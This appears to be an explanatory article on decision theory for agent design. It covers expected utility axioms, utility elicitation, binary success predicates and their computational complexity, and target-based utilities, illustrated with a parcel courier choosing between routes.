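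A lottery whose prizes are other lotteries counts as the single lottery with the same overall probabilities. Poole and Mackworth make this a separate axiom on artint.info and nickname it "no fun in gambling". If an agent enjoys gambling, the designer has to include that enjoyment in the outcomes.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers L to M if and only if L's expected utility is at least as high as M's, and that u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. In *Expected Utility*, Fishburn (1988) gives the same result with three axioms because he combines completeness and transitivity into one.

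The axioms restrict how utilities combine with probabilities, but not which outcomes have high utility. Poole and Mackworth imagine Chris, who has $29 and badly wants a toy that costs $30. Chris would happily bet $9 against someone else's $1 on a fair coin toss, because the $9 is not much use to Chris without the extra dollar. The bet loses $4 on average, but Chris's preferences still satisfy all four axioms.

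### Building the utilities

The proof also gives a method for finding the numbers. The designer assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome, on time, and 0 to the worst, lost. To find the utility of "late", the designer compares a guaranteed late delivery with the gamble [p: on time, 1 − p: lost] for different values of p. When p is 0, the late delivery is better, and when p is 1, the gamble is better. Raising p can only improve the gamble, so the preference switches once, and by continuity the designer is indifferent at the switching point. The value of p there is the utility of "late". Suppose it is 0.6, and the same procedure gives 0.4 for "returned".

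The steady route delivers the parcel late with probability 0.9 and returns it with probability 0.1. By independence, the designer can replace each of these outcomes with the gamble that is equally good. The parcel then arrives on time with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 and is otherwise lost. The fast route is already a gamble between these two outcomes, with probability 0.7 of arriving on time, so it is better than the steady route.

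That last step also uses independence. The gambles [0.7: on time, 0.3: lost] and [0.58: on time, 0.42: lost] share a 0.58 probability of "on time" and a 0.3 probability of "lost". They differ only in the remaining 0.12, which is "on time" in the first and "lost" in the second, so the agent can ignore the rest.

The figure of 0.58 is the steady route's expected utility. The same replacement turns any lottery into a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, where the probability of the best outcome is p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …, the lottery's expected utility. It makes sense to average the utilities because each one is a probability of getting the best outcome, and averaging combines such probabilities.

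To prove uniqueness, suppose the expected values of another function v represent the same preferences. Every outcome A is exactly as good as the gamble [u(A): best, 1 − u(A): worst], so v must give A and the gamble the same value:

v(A) = u(A)v(best) + [1 − u(A)]v(worst) = [v(best) − v(worst)]u(A) + v(worst).

So v = au + b, where a and b are constants and a is positive. Conversely, any such change to u turns every lottery's expected utility E into aE + b, which leaves the order of the lotteries unchanged.

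The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who finds a holiday in Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. One cannot tell from either number whether the traveller loves Cardiff or merely dislikes it least of the three.

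### One ranking, two routes

If an on-time delivery has utility 1, a returned one 0.4 and a lost one 0, the courier's choice of route depends on x, the utility of a late delivery. The fast route's expected utility is 0.7 whatever the value of x, and the steady route's is 0.9x + 0.04.

| Utility of "late" | Fast | Steady | Slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.56 | Fast |
| 0.733 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | Fast or steady |
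| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Steady |

The ranking of the four outcomes is the same in every row. The courier switches routes at about 0.73 only because of how good a late delivery is compared with the best and worst outcomes. The courier never chooses the slow route, because the steady route dominates it.

The designer can check a utility by looking at the choices it implies. If "late" has a value of 0.6, the courier will give up a certain late delivery for any gamble with more than a 0.6 chance of arriving on time, even one that could lose almost four parcels in ten. If the designer would not accept that, the value should be higher.

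### Two meanings of "cardinal"

A utility of 0.6 for a late delivery does not mean that the customer gets 60 per cent of the satisfaction of a punctual one. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, however, did think of utility as an amount. In 1738, he proposed that each further gain in wealth adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth, and that people should judge gambles by their expected utility.

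Fishburn uses the equation u($300) = ½u($0) + ½u($800) to show how Bernoulli's approach differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, it means that a person is indifferent between a certain $300 and an even chance of $0 or $800. For Bernoulli, it means that the person's preference for $300 over $0 is exactly as intense as their preference for $800 over $300, with no chance involved. Under his logarithmic formula, this is true of someone who starts with $450, because going from $450 to $750 and from $750 to $1,250 both multiply their wealth by 5/3.

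The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern only preferences between lotteries, so they do not support Bernoulli's reading. Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases without given probabilities and, according to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), warned against confusing the new utility with the older notion of utility in riskless situations. Daniel Ellsberg made a similar point in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954). Economists were using one word for the results of two measuring procedures, and those results would not necessarily match.

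In *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal* (1958), William Baumol stressed that the purpose of the von Neumann-Morgenstern numbers is to rank lotteries. Suppose "late" has a utility of 0.8, so the steady route scores 0.76 and the fast route 0.70. Squaring these scores, or applying any other increasing function to them, keeps them in the same order. But if the designer squares the utilities of the outcomes before averaging them, the steady route drops to about 0.59 while the fast route stays at 0.70, which reverses the ranking. The utilities of outcomes are therefore cardinal, even though the scores for lotteries need only be ordinal.

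Strength of preference can be measured without gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 1936 construction of this kind by Franz Alt. One method is to ask a person which improvement matters more, from lost to late or from late to on time. If there are enough outcomes, the person can look for one exactly halfway between two others. Repeating this builds a scale v whose differences measure strength of preference.

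James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin, in *Relative Risk Aversion* (1982), connect the two scales by writing the utility for risky choices, u, as a function of strength of preference, v, so that u = f(v). If f is a straight line, the scales differ at most in their zero and unit, and Dyer and Sarin call the person relatively risk neutral. Such a person is indifferent between an even gamble on two outcomes and the outcome halfway between them in strength of preference. If f flattens as v increases, the person prefers the halfway outcome.

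The difference can decide which route the courier takes. Suppose customers rate their satisfaction at 10 for on time, 6 for late, 4 for returned and 0 for lost. The average rating is then 7 for the fast route and 5.8 for the steady one. But suppose f, which converts ratings into utilities for risky choices, is a square root. After dividing the ratings by 10, "late" has a utility of about 0.77 and "returned" about 0.63, so the steady route averages 0.76 and the fast one 0.70. An agent that averages the numbers it receives treats them as utilities for risky choices, even if the designer collected them as satisfaction ratings.

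### Continuity and the price of a prohibition

The axioms are usually presented as conditions of rationality, but they also limit what a designer can ask for. Continuity excludes absolute priorities, such as the lexicographic ranking that puts safety before speed. Fishburn explains that continuity rules out infinitely undesirable prospects, and that without it a utility might have to be a list of numbers instead of a single number.

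Suppose the designer wants the courier never to cut through a closed construction site. Arriving on time is better than arriving late, and both are better than trespassing. By continuity, some gamble between arriving on time and trespassing is exactly as good as arriving late for certain. The courier must therefore accept some risk of trespassing for a chance of arriving on time.

The utilities determine how much risk of trespassing the courier accepts. Let the gain from punctuality be 1 and the penalty for trespassing 1,000. A short cut that secures the gain but carries a probability q of trespassing changes expected utility by 1 − 1,000q, so the courier takes it whenever q is below 1 in 1,000. A penalty of a million lowers the limit to 1 in a million, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. Small risks also accumulate. If q is 1 in 2,000, the courier takes the short cut every time, and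 over 10,000 trips it trespasses about five times on average. The chance that it never trespasses is less than 1 per cent.

The argument for continuity is that people trade small risks of terrible outcomes against modest gains. Most people who say that nothing is worth risking their lives still cross the road to buy a newspaper. Poole and Mackworth describe a cautious person with a million dollars, for whom $999,000 has a utility of about 0.9997 on a scale where losing everything is 0 and keeping the full million is 1. This person would pay $1,000 to remove a 0.03 per cent chance of losing everything, but would accept the risk rather than pay much more. An insurer can charge $600 for the cover and pay out about $300 on average, which leaves both sides better off.

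An absolute priority works badly when every option carries some risk, even if, as a designer might argue, people's tolerance for such risks is no reason to build it into a machine. A courier for which trespassing is infinitely bad has to choose the route with the lowest probability of trespassing and can consider punctuality only to break exact ties. It would take a ten-hour detour to reduce the risk from 1.1 in a billion to 1 in a billion. Absolute priorities make sense only if the agent can treat some risks as exactly equal, for instance by ignoring all those below a threshold. A designer who uses finite utilities avoids this problem but has to choose how much weight to give each prohibition.

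### Independence and the Allais choices

Critics reject the independence axiom more often than any other. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016) describes the economist Paul Samuelson as initially a severe critic of the theory, but he later defended the axiom. Sugar can change how much someone enjoys coffee because they consume the two together. The possible results of a lottery never happen together, so there is less reason for the value of one to depend on what the others would have been.

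In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published a set of choices that challenges this argument. In the version on artint.info, each option is equivalent to drawing one of 100 tickets with these prizes.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | $0 | $2.5m | $1m |
| C | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2.5m | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, and D to C, because the chances of winning are almost the same and the prize is larger. No utilities fit both preferences. After removing what A and B have in common, the first preference requires

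0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($2.5m) + 0.01u($0),

and the second requires the opposite. By independence, the last column should not affect either choice, because within each pair its prizes are identical.

Savage reported that he first chose A and D himself. He then arranged the prizes by ticket, saw that the last column could not matter, and decided that his preference for D had been a mistake. On this view, the Allais choices are an error that a designer would not want an agent to copy.

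Another reply is that the table describes the outcomes too coarsely, as with the diner and the frog legs. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than winning nothing in a lottery that one would probably have lost anyway. If $0 under option B is a separate and worse outcome, the common choices no longer conflict with independence. A designer can use this reply when a customer would in fact be more disappointed by that $0. But if the designer lets any difference between lotteries create a new outcome, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

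A third approach gives up independence but keeps stochastic dominance. John Quiggin proposed a rule of this kind in 1982. Expected utility is the worst outcome's utility plus each step up in utility multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Quiggin's rule first passes that probability through an increasing weighting function w, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p² and $0, $1m and $2.5m have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, option A scores 1 and option B scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, while C scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and D scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. The rule therefore ranks A above B and D above C, because a drop in probability from 100 to 99 per cent lowers the score more than a drop from 11 to 10 per cent.

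With this approach, an agent can lose money when decisions come in stages. Fishburn describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which a majority of 95 people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Suppose an agent with these preferences has a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage, where it will get $3,000. It pays a cent to replace the $3,000 with an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, because this gives it a 20 per cent chance overall. If it reaches the second stage, it prefers the certain $3,000 and pays another cent to switch back. It has then paid two cents for the same $3,000 it would have received without trading. An agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, or by predicting that it will switch back and refusing the first trade. So the argument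 does not prove that rationality requires independence, but a designer who gives up independence also has to specify how the agent treats its earlier plans.

Capping the risk is a natural way to make a prohibition firm, but it has the same issue. Suppose the courier must keep the chance of trespassing below 1 in 10,000 and otherwise maximise punctuality. It is then allowed to take a short cut with a risk of 0.9 in 10,000. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the courier gets this choice or goes on an errand with a risk of 1.5 in 10,000. The overall risk is 1.2 in 10,000 with the short cut, which exceeds the cap, and 0.75 in 10,000 without it. Whether the courier may take the short cut therefore depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, which independence rules out.

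### Completeness and partly specified utilities

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann argued that completeness is perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, even as a standard for ideal reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Someone may have no view about which is better without being confused. The encyclopedia also describes a common reply, which it traces to Richard Jeffrey, that rationality doesn't require preferences to be complete, but it should be possible to complete them without violating the other conditions.

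Aumann proved that, under suitable versions of the remaining axioms, some utility function still agrees with every strict preference the agent has. If the agent prefers L to M, then L has the higher expected utility. The reverse need not hold, since one lottery can have a higher expected utility than another even when the agent does not compare the two. An agent that maximises such a function will never choose an option when it prefers another available one, but some of its choices will depend on comparisons the designer never made.

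Keeping a whole set of utility functions and looking for conclusions that hold under all of them, as with an incomplete ranking, is often more informative. Suppose the designer can say only that "late" is worth between 0.65 and 0.85, with the other utilities as before. Values below about 0.73 favour the fast route and higher values favour the steady route, so the designer has to narrow the range. If the range had been 0.75 to 0.85, every value in it would have favoured the steady route, and a more precise number would not have changed the choice.

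### Eliciting the numbers

The textbook chapter *Utilities* describes how to find a utility by asking questions. A person ranks A above B and B above C, then chooses between B and a lottery with 100 tickets, of which 50 win A and the rest win C. If they prefer B, the questioner increases the number of tickets that win A. If they prefer the lottery, the questioner reduces it. If the person is indifferent when 75 tickets win A, B gets a utility of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 6 on a scale from 0 to 8.

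If each question halves the remaining range, seven questions narrow it to less than 0.01. The courier has two intermediate outcomes, so the designer must answer 14 questions, compared with at most five to rank all four outcomes. These questions are also harder, because the designer must judge whether a 70 per cent chance is good enough instead of just which outcome is better.

People often answer questions about their preferences inconsistently. Fishburn describes a pattern called preference reversal, in which someone prefers a 90 per cent chance of $30 to a 30 per cent chance of $100, but would sell the first lottery for $25 and the second for no less than $27. If each lottery is as good as its lowest selling price, the prices imply that the second is better. A designer who elicits utilities from prices would therefore rank the lotteries differently from one who uses direct choices. Some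 people's answers do not fit any utility function. In a 1954 study, Kenneth May asked 62 students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 gave cyclic preferences.

The wording of the options also affects which one people choose. In another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, which Poole and Mackworth describe, people considered a disease expected to kill 600. Given a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the same option was described as 400 deaths, only 22 per cent chose it. A designer who asks about a 60 per cent chance of punctual delivery may likewise get a different answer from one who asks about a 40 per cent chance of losing the parcel.

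Even consistent answers can be hard to interpret. Someone who values a late delivery at 0.6 but weights probabilities by w(p) = p² is indifferent at p ≈ 0.77, because 0.77² is about 0.6. A person whose strength of preference for "late" is 0.6 and whose attitude to risk follows a square root gives the same answer. The answer doesn't show whether the person dislikes risk or puts extra weight on certainty, and the designer may want the courier to share only one of these attitudes. Difficulties like these helped make researchers more sceptical. *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985. From confidence to scepticism* (Moscati, 2017) describes how they began the 1950s confident that they could measure the utility of money with the theory, but from the mid-1970s came to doubt both the theory and the meaning of the measurements.

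How much an error matters depends on which number is wrong. Suppose "late" is really worth 0.75, but the designer writes 0.70. The courier takes the fast route, which scores 0.70, although the steady route would score 0.715, so it loses only 0.015. The loss from misjudging "late" in a choice between these two routes is at most 0.9 times the error, because the probability of a late delivery differs by 0.9 between them. If the utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the errors are small, the losses are small.

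Mistakes in large penalties are more serious. Suppose the designer sets the penalty for trespassing at 1,000 when it should be 100,000. If a short cut gains 1 but has a 1 in 2,000 chance of trespassing, the courier calculates an expected loss of 0.5 and takes the short cut, although the true expected loss is 50. Eliciting this penalty with a single gamble would require someone to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 100,000, which few people can do reliably. The designer could use smaller comparisons, such as judging that trespassing is 100 times as bad as losing a parcel, and that losing a parcel is 1,000 times as bad as being late. But the errors multiply too, so if both factors are half what they should be, the penalty will be a quarter of what it should be.

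## Binary preferences, which mark success or failure

A designer who cannot put a reliable number on a lost parcel or a trespass can just decide which runs count as successes. Wooldridge and colleagues call the resulting success predicate, Ψ, a predicate task specification, and introduce it as a special case of giving each run a utility. Goodwin (1993), in *Formalizing Properties of Agents*, starts instead with a binary scale of success, which he calls the simplest, and then refines it into a numeric measure of how well the agent did the task. This measure corresponds to an economist's utility function.

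Goodwin defines a binary task by the set of all histories in which the agent accomplishes it. He doesn't expect any program to store this set, which is infinite if the task has no time limit. He counts only observable behaviour, so "Go outside and open your umbrella if it is raining" is a task, but "Go outside and see if it is raining" is not, because someone who watches the agent get wet still can't tell whether it has registered the rain.

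Whether an agent succeeds also depends on its environment. Wooldridge and colleagues therefore pair the predicate Ψ with an environment Env and call the pair ⟨Env, Ψ⟩ a task environment. For example, the predicate "the parcel reaches the customer" is easier to satisfy in a town with one good road than in a town where bridges close without warning.

### Judging an agent by its runs

A success predicate judges one run at a time, but the same agent can produce many different runs. Wooldridge and colleagues give three standards for judging the agent as a whole. The pessimistic standard requires Ψ(r) = 1 for every run r that the agent can produce, so an agent that fails on a single possible run fails overall. The optimistic standard requires Ψ(r) = 1 for at least one possible run. If the probabilities are known, a designer can instead use the probability of success:

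P(Ψ | Ag, Env) = the sum of P(r | Ag, Env) over all runs r with Ψ(r) = 1.

In the slides, a robot on a small grid follows a fixed plan of five moves to reach a goal. Each move works with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the robot sideways. The probability that all five moves work is 0.8⁵ = 0.32768, and the robot has a further 0.00008 chance of reaching the goal by another path, so its probability of success is 0.32776. The robot fails by the pessimistic standard and passes by the optimistic one, and the same would be true if it succeeded 999 times in 1,000 or only once in 1,000.

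When outcomes have only two levels, maximin and maximax reduce to these two standards. The standards need no probabilities, but they put every agent that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails in the same class.

### Reaching good states and avoiding bad ones

Two types of success predicate are especially common. An achievement task has a set G of good states, and a run succeeds if it reaches at least one of them. A maintenance task has a set B of bad states, and a run succeeds if it avoids all of them. Wooldridge and colleagues compare both to games against the environment. The agent wins an achievement game if it can force the environment into a good state, and it wins a maintenance game if the environment cannot force it into a bad one.

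Every run either reaches a given set of states or avoids it, but an agent judged by the pessimistic standard can fail at both tasks. For example, a courier that delivers on some runs and fails on others can't guarantee either that it will reach the customer or that it won't.

Small differences in how achievement is defined can change which runs succeed. If a run only has to pass through a good state, a courier that hands over the parcel and then takes it back has succeeded. It would fail under Poole and Mackworth's definition, which requires the goal to be true in a final state.

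A courier that never leaves the depot passes many maintenance tests, because it never trespasses or loses a parcel on the road. Achievement tasks without a deadline have a related problem, because an observer can never say that an idle agent has failed. If the task is to put block A on block B by 5 pm, anyone can check at 5 pm whether the agent has succeeded. Goodwin draws a comparison with computer programs, which are partially correct if they never give a wrong answer, and totally correct if they also always give an answer and stop. He uses "success" to mean the equivalent of total correctness.

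The set of bad states also depends on what the designer includes in a state. In one of Goodwin's examples, a thermostat must not let a room stay above 22 degrees for more than three minutes at a time. No set of temperatures can express this condition, but a set of states can if each state also records how long the room has been too warm. If each state records the whole history so far, any success predicate Ψ on runs of limited length becomes an achievement task, where G contains the completed histories that satisfy Ψ. The number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the runs, and temporal logic is a more compact notation.

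Wooldridge and Dunne, in *Optimistic and Disjunctive Agent Design Problems*, also consider tasks that combine the two types, such as delivering the parcel without ever entering the construction site. Joining the conditions into one predicate makes trespassing as bad as failing to deliver. Suppose the usual road delivers the parcel with probability 0.9, while a short cut delivers it with probability 0.95 but has an independent 0.02 chance of trespassing. The short cut succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so a courier that maximises its probability of success takes it. A designer who considers trespassing much worse than a failed delivery cannot express that with this predicate.

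### How hard it is to find an agent that always succeeds

The agent design problem is to decide whether any agent can satisfy a given success predicate on every run. Wooldridge proved that, in the most general case he considered, this problem is PSPACE-complete for both achievement and maintenance tasks, as is comparing outcomes in a CP-net with cycles.

The result depends on how one describes the environment. In *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, Stewart assumes finitely many states and actions, and a program that quickly computes the possible next states from the history so far and the latest action. The environment may respond to an action in several ways, and a run can contain at most b actions. Wooldridge had tried to limit runs to a length "polynomial in" the numbers of states and actions. Stewart objects that this makes no sense as a condition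 on an environment, but he proves the result again with the explicit limit b. His proof of hardness uses an environment with three states and two actions. Even there, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run, and the next state can depend on which history has occurred.

Without a limit on the length of runs, the problem is undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case. For achievement, if some agent can guarantee reaching a good state, a search with longer and longer limits will eventually find it. Otherwise, the search never ends. For maintenance, the same kind of search can confirm that the environment can force a bad state, but no general procedure can confirm every case in which an agent stays safe for ever.

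*On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) summarises the earlier results for runs with a limited number of actions. The table applies to both achievement and maintenance tasks.

| What determines the next state | Difficulty of deciding whether some agent always succeeds |
|---|---|
| The whole history, with several possible responses to an action | PSPACE-complete |
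| The whole history, with one response to each action | NP-complete |
| Only the current state and action | Solvable in polynomial time |

A construction in their paper shows why history makes the problem hard even when the environment is deterministic. The environment goes through n states in order, and in each one the agent chooses "true" or "false". The environment then substitutes the n values into a logical formula and enters the good state only if the formula is true. Designing a successful agent therefore means finding values that satisfy the formula, which is a standard NP-complete problem. If the environment chooses some of the values, the agent needs a good reply to each of its choices, and with many alternating choices the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

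When only the current state matters, the designer can work backwards. For an achievement task, the designer marks all the good states, then marks every state with an action that is certain to lead to a marked state, repeating this second step until nothing changes. Suppose a courier at the depot can take a bridge, which leads either to the customer or to a dead end, or a tunnel, which always leads to a crossroads. From there, a road always leads to the customer. The designer marks the customer's address first, then the crossroads, then the depot, which shows that the courier can guarantee delivery by taking the tunnel. For a maintenance task, the designer starts with all the states that aren't bad and repeatedly removes any state where every action might lead outside the remaining set. Neither procedure needs more rounds than there are states.

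An agent that responds to whole histories may also be too large to store. Laurence and colleagues therefore study reactive agents, which choose an action from the current state alone and so need only a table with one action per state. In environments that depend on history, deciding whether a reactive agent can always succeed is NP-complete if each action has only one possible response. If actions can have several, the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe lies between NP and PSPACE. However, a reactive agent may be unable to succeed where an agent with memory would, as with the courier that has to remember knocking at the front door.

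Stewart argues that the usual limit on run length suits achievement better than maintenance. A search for data on the internet should finish quickly, but a web crawler should never get into files for which it has no clearance, however long it runs. When he allows exponentially longer runs, the maintenance problem becomes far harder still. Wooldridge and Dunne define an easier, optimistic version of the achievement problem, in which the agent needs only some chance of reaching a good state. A single successful run proves that this chance exists, and a program can check a run of limited length quickly, so the problem is no harder than NP even when the environment can respond in several ways.

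A success predicate is short to write, but finding an agent that always satisfies it can be very hard, and in many environments no such agent exists. For example, if any van can break down, no courier can guarantee delivery, so the designer has to compare couriers by their probability of success.

### Why two classes need no measurement

Economists call preferences dichotomous when they divide the alternatives into good and bad. For example, a school that needs four classrooms in one building may be satisfied with any set of rooms that includes them and consider every other allocation equally useless. Voters can express such preferences on approval ballots. Dichotomous preferences lead to the same choices, even under risk, whether one treats them as a ranking or as a pair of utilities.

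To prove this, let s be the utility of success and f the utility of failure, with s > f. If a lottery succeeds with probability p, its expected utility is

ps + (1 − p)f = f + (s − f)p.

Since s − f is positive, the lottery with the higher p has the higher expected utility, whatever the values of s and f. With s = 1 and f = 0, expected utility is the probability of success.

The equivalence already fails with three levels, because the choice between the middle outcome and a gamble on the other two depends on how much better each outcome is than the one below it.

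Other rules that disagree over the courier's four outcomes also agree when there are only two. One lottery dominates another exactly when it has a higher probability of success, so dominance ranks every pair of lotteries except ties. Comparing lotteries in pairs gives the same order, because if L succeeds with probability p and M with probability q, the probability that only L succeeds minus the probability that only M succeeds is p − q, even when their results are not independent. Cycles like those among Efron's dice are therefore impossible. Quiggin's rule gives each lottery a score of w(p), which also produces the same order if w is strictly increasing.

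Binary preferences remove much of the dispute over independence, as the Allais choices show. If success means winning anything, option A beats B with a success probability of 1 against 0.99, and C beats D with 0.11 against 0.10. If success means winning at least $2.5m, B beats A and D beats C. No single definition of success favours both A and D, the combination that violates independence.

Only quantile rules still differ, because they ignore some differences in probability. A courier that maximises the τ-quantile treats a route as a success if its probability of failure is below τ and makes no further distinctions between routes. This is a form of satisficing.

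When the environment has probabilities, a designer can use binary preferences to rank agents by how often they succeed, without grading the quality of each result. Goodwin warns that a binary scale gives no way to compare the capability of two agents, which is true if the only question is whether an agent succeeds.

### Three tests for the courier

The ranking of the courier's outcomes leaves three places to draw the line between success and failure.

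| What counts as success | Fast | Steady | Slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | Fast |
| Delivered (on time or late) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Steady |
| Not lost (on time, late or returned) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | Steady or slow |

A courier that succeeds only if the parcel arrives on time accepts a 0.3 chance of losing it, since it treats a late parcel as no better than a lost one. If any delivery counts as success, the courier takes the steady route. If the parcel only has to survive, the courier is indifferent between the steady and slow routes, even though the steady route dominates the slow one and every customer who shares the designer's ranking would prefer it.

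The probabilities of success are the same as those in the dominance table, because each possible cutoff between success and failure corresponds to one level of the ranking. A courier with a single pass-or-fail test can therefore never strictly prefer a dominated route, but it can be indifferent between that route and the one that dominates it. The designer can fix this by adding a second test, so that the courier chooses by "not lost" and breaks ties by "delivered". As with any absolute priority, the second test matters only when the first gives an exact tie.

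A predicate may not respect the ranking. If a programming error marks "on time" and "returned" as successes and the other two outcomes as failures, the slow route succeeds with probability 0.2 and the steady route with probability 0.1, so the courier strictly prefers the slow route. A designer who has already ranked the outcomes can prevent this by checking that no failure ranks above a success.

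### Utilities as uncertain targets

None of the three tests can express the view that a late delivery is nearly as good as a punctual one, while a returned parcel is much worse but still better than a lost one. A designer can express this view by leaving the threshold between success and failure uncertain.

Suppose the levels of the ranking are numbered from 1 (worst) to n (best), and a utility function u gives the worst outcome 0 and the best 1. A target level is drawn at random, and it is level k with probability u(k) − u(k − 1), for k from 2 to n. These probabilities are positive and add up to u(n) − u(1) = 1. An outcome at level j meets the target if the target is level j or lower. The probabilities of those targets add up to u(j), so each outcome's utility is its probability of meeting the target. If the target is independent of the lottery's result, the lottery's probability of meeting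 it is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, which is the lottery's expected utility.

Suppose a late delivery has a utility of 0.9 and a returned parcel 0.4. The target is then "returned or better" with probability 0.4, "late or better" with probability 0.5, and "on time" with probability 0.1. The steady route meets these targets with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0, so it succeeds with probability

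0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.85.

This matches the steady route's expected utility in the earlier comparison. Lowering the utility of "late" to 0.6 makes the courier switch to the fast route. This change is equivalent to moving a probability of 0.3 from the target "late or better" to the target "on time".

Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi proposed this reading in *Expected Utility without Utility* (1996), and Robert Bordley and LiCalzi developed it in *Decision Analysis Using Targets Instead of Utility Functions* (2000). It resembles comparing each option with a benchmark lottery, except that a tie counts as a full success. The designer also starts with the utilities they want and works out the benchmark that produces them, rather than accepting whatever utility function an arbitrary benchmark produces.

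For a continuous quantity such as money, the utility function is the target's cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that the target is no higher than a given amount. Its slope shows how likely the target is to lie near that amount. If all targets between zero and some maximum are equally likely, utility is a straight line. If low targets are more likely than high ones, utility flattens as the amount rises, as it does for a risk-averse person. If a shopkeeper's target is the rent, which is most likely about £1,000, their utility is steepest near that amount. They may gamble when they have £600 and play safe when they have £1,400.

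The method requires utilities with an upper and a lower limit. Any utility function on finitely many outcomes has both, and a positive affine transformation can rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility of wealth has neither limit, so a designer would first have to restrict it to a range of wealth.

Independence is just as important. If the steady route's returned parcels all fall on days when the target is "late or better", its probability of success drops from 0.85 to 0.8. If they all fall on days when the target is "returned or better", it rises to 0.9. Either way, the probability of success no longer equals expected utility.

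The courier also must not learn the target before it sets off. If it did, it would take the fast route when the target was "on time" and could take the steady route otherwise. Its probability of success would rise to 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.92. That is an improvement if the target is a real deadline that varies between customers. But if the designer invented the target to represent a customer's utilities, the average utility falls to 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.835, because one time in ten the courier takes a route that the customer considers worse.

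### Turning graded scores into pass/fail labels

Russo (2026) applies the same idea to machine learning in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. The paper studies a method in which a system collects runs, keeps the successful ones and learns to imitate their actions. The method needs a binary label for each run, but many tasks give a run a graded score, or return. Russo scales the return Y to lie between 0 and 1 and labels the run a success with probability Y. This is the same as drawing a target uniformly between 0 and 1 and checking whether Y reaches it. The average label equals the average return, so a policy that maximises its probability of success also maximises its expected return. Russo's guarantee that exact imitation of successful runs never makes the policy worse therefore extends to graded returns.

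The labels add noise. If every run of a policy scores 0.85, one run is enough to measure its return, but the proportion of successes among 100 labelled runs has a standard error of about 0.036.

A common alternative is to call a run successful if its return exceeds a fixed threshold. Russo illustrates the effect with 100 options that a learner initially tries equally often. One gives returns close to 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often give returns near 0 or 1. If the probability of labelling a run successful is proportional to its return, one round of imitating the successful runs raises the share of the good option from 1 per cent to 0.9/(0.9 + 99 × 0.5), or about 1.8 per cent.

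A threshold can do better, because the good option passes it much more reliably than the others. If the 99 erratic options all follow a typical U-shaped distribution (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5), a threshold of 0.8 raises the good option's share to about 3 per cent. A threshold of 0.98 lowers it to about 0.6 per cent, because the erratic options reach returns that high more often than the good one does. Russo finds the same pattern in his version, where moderately high thresholds speed up improvement and very high ones make the average return worse.

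## What an agent does when only success counts

In Russo's example, a very high threshold favoured the erratic options because the steady one rarely reached it. An agent that maximises its probability of success has the same reason to take risks whenever its safe options fall short of the target.

### Taking risks to reach a target

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analysed this behaviour in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). Their gambler needs a fixed sum and wants only to maximise the chance of reaching it. *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos in the presence of inflation* illustrates the problem with Mr G, who owes money to a loan shark, can raise it only at the shark's own casino, and will survive only if he reaches his target.

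A bet on red at American roulette pays even money and wins with probability 18/38, or about 0.474. Siegrist's article *How to Gamble If You Must* compares two strategies for such bets. In timid play, the gambler always makes the minimum bet. In bold play, the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. The table shows the probability of reaching 20 units when the minimum bet is one unit.

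| Starting money | Bold play | Timid play |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.224 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 0.259 |
| 15 | 0.723 | 0.534 |

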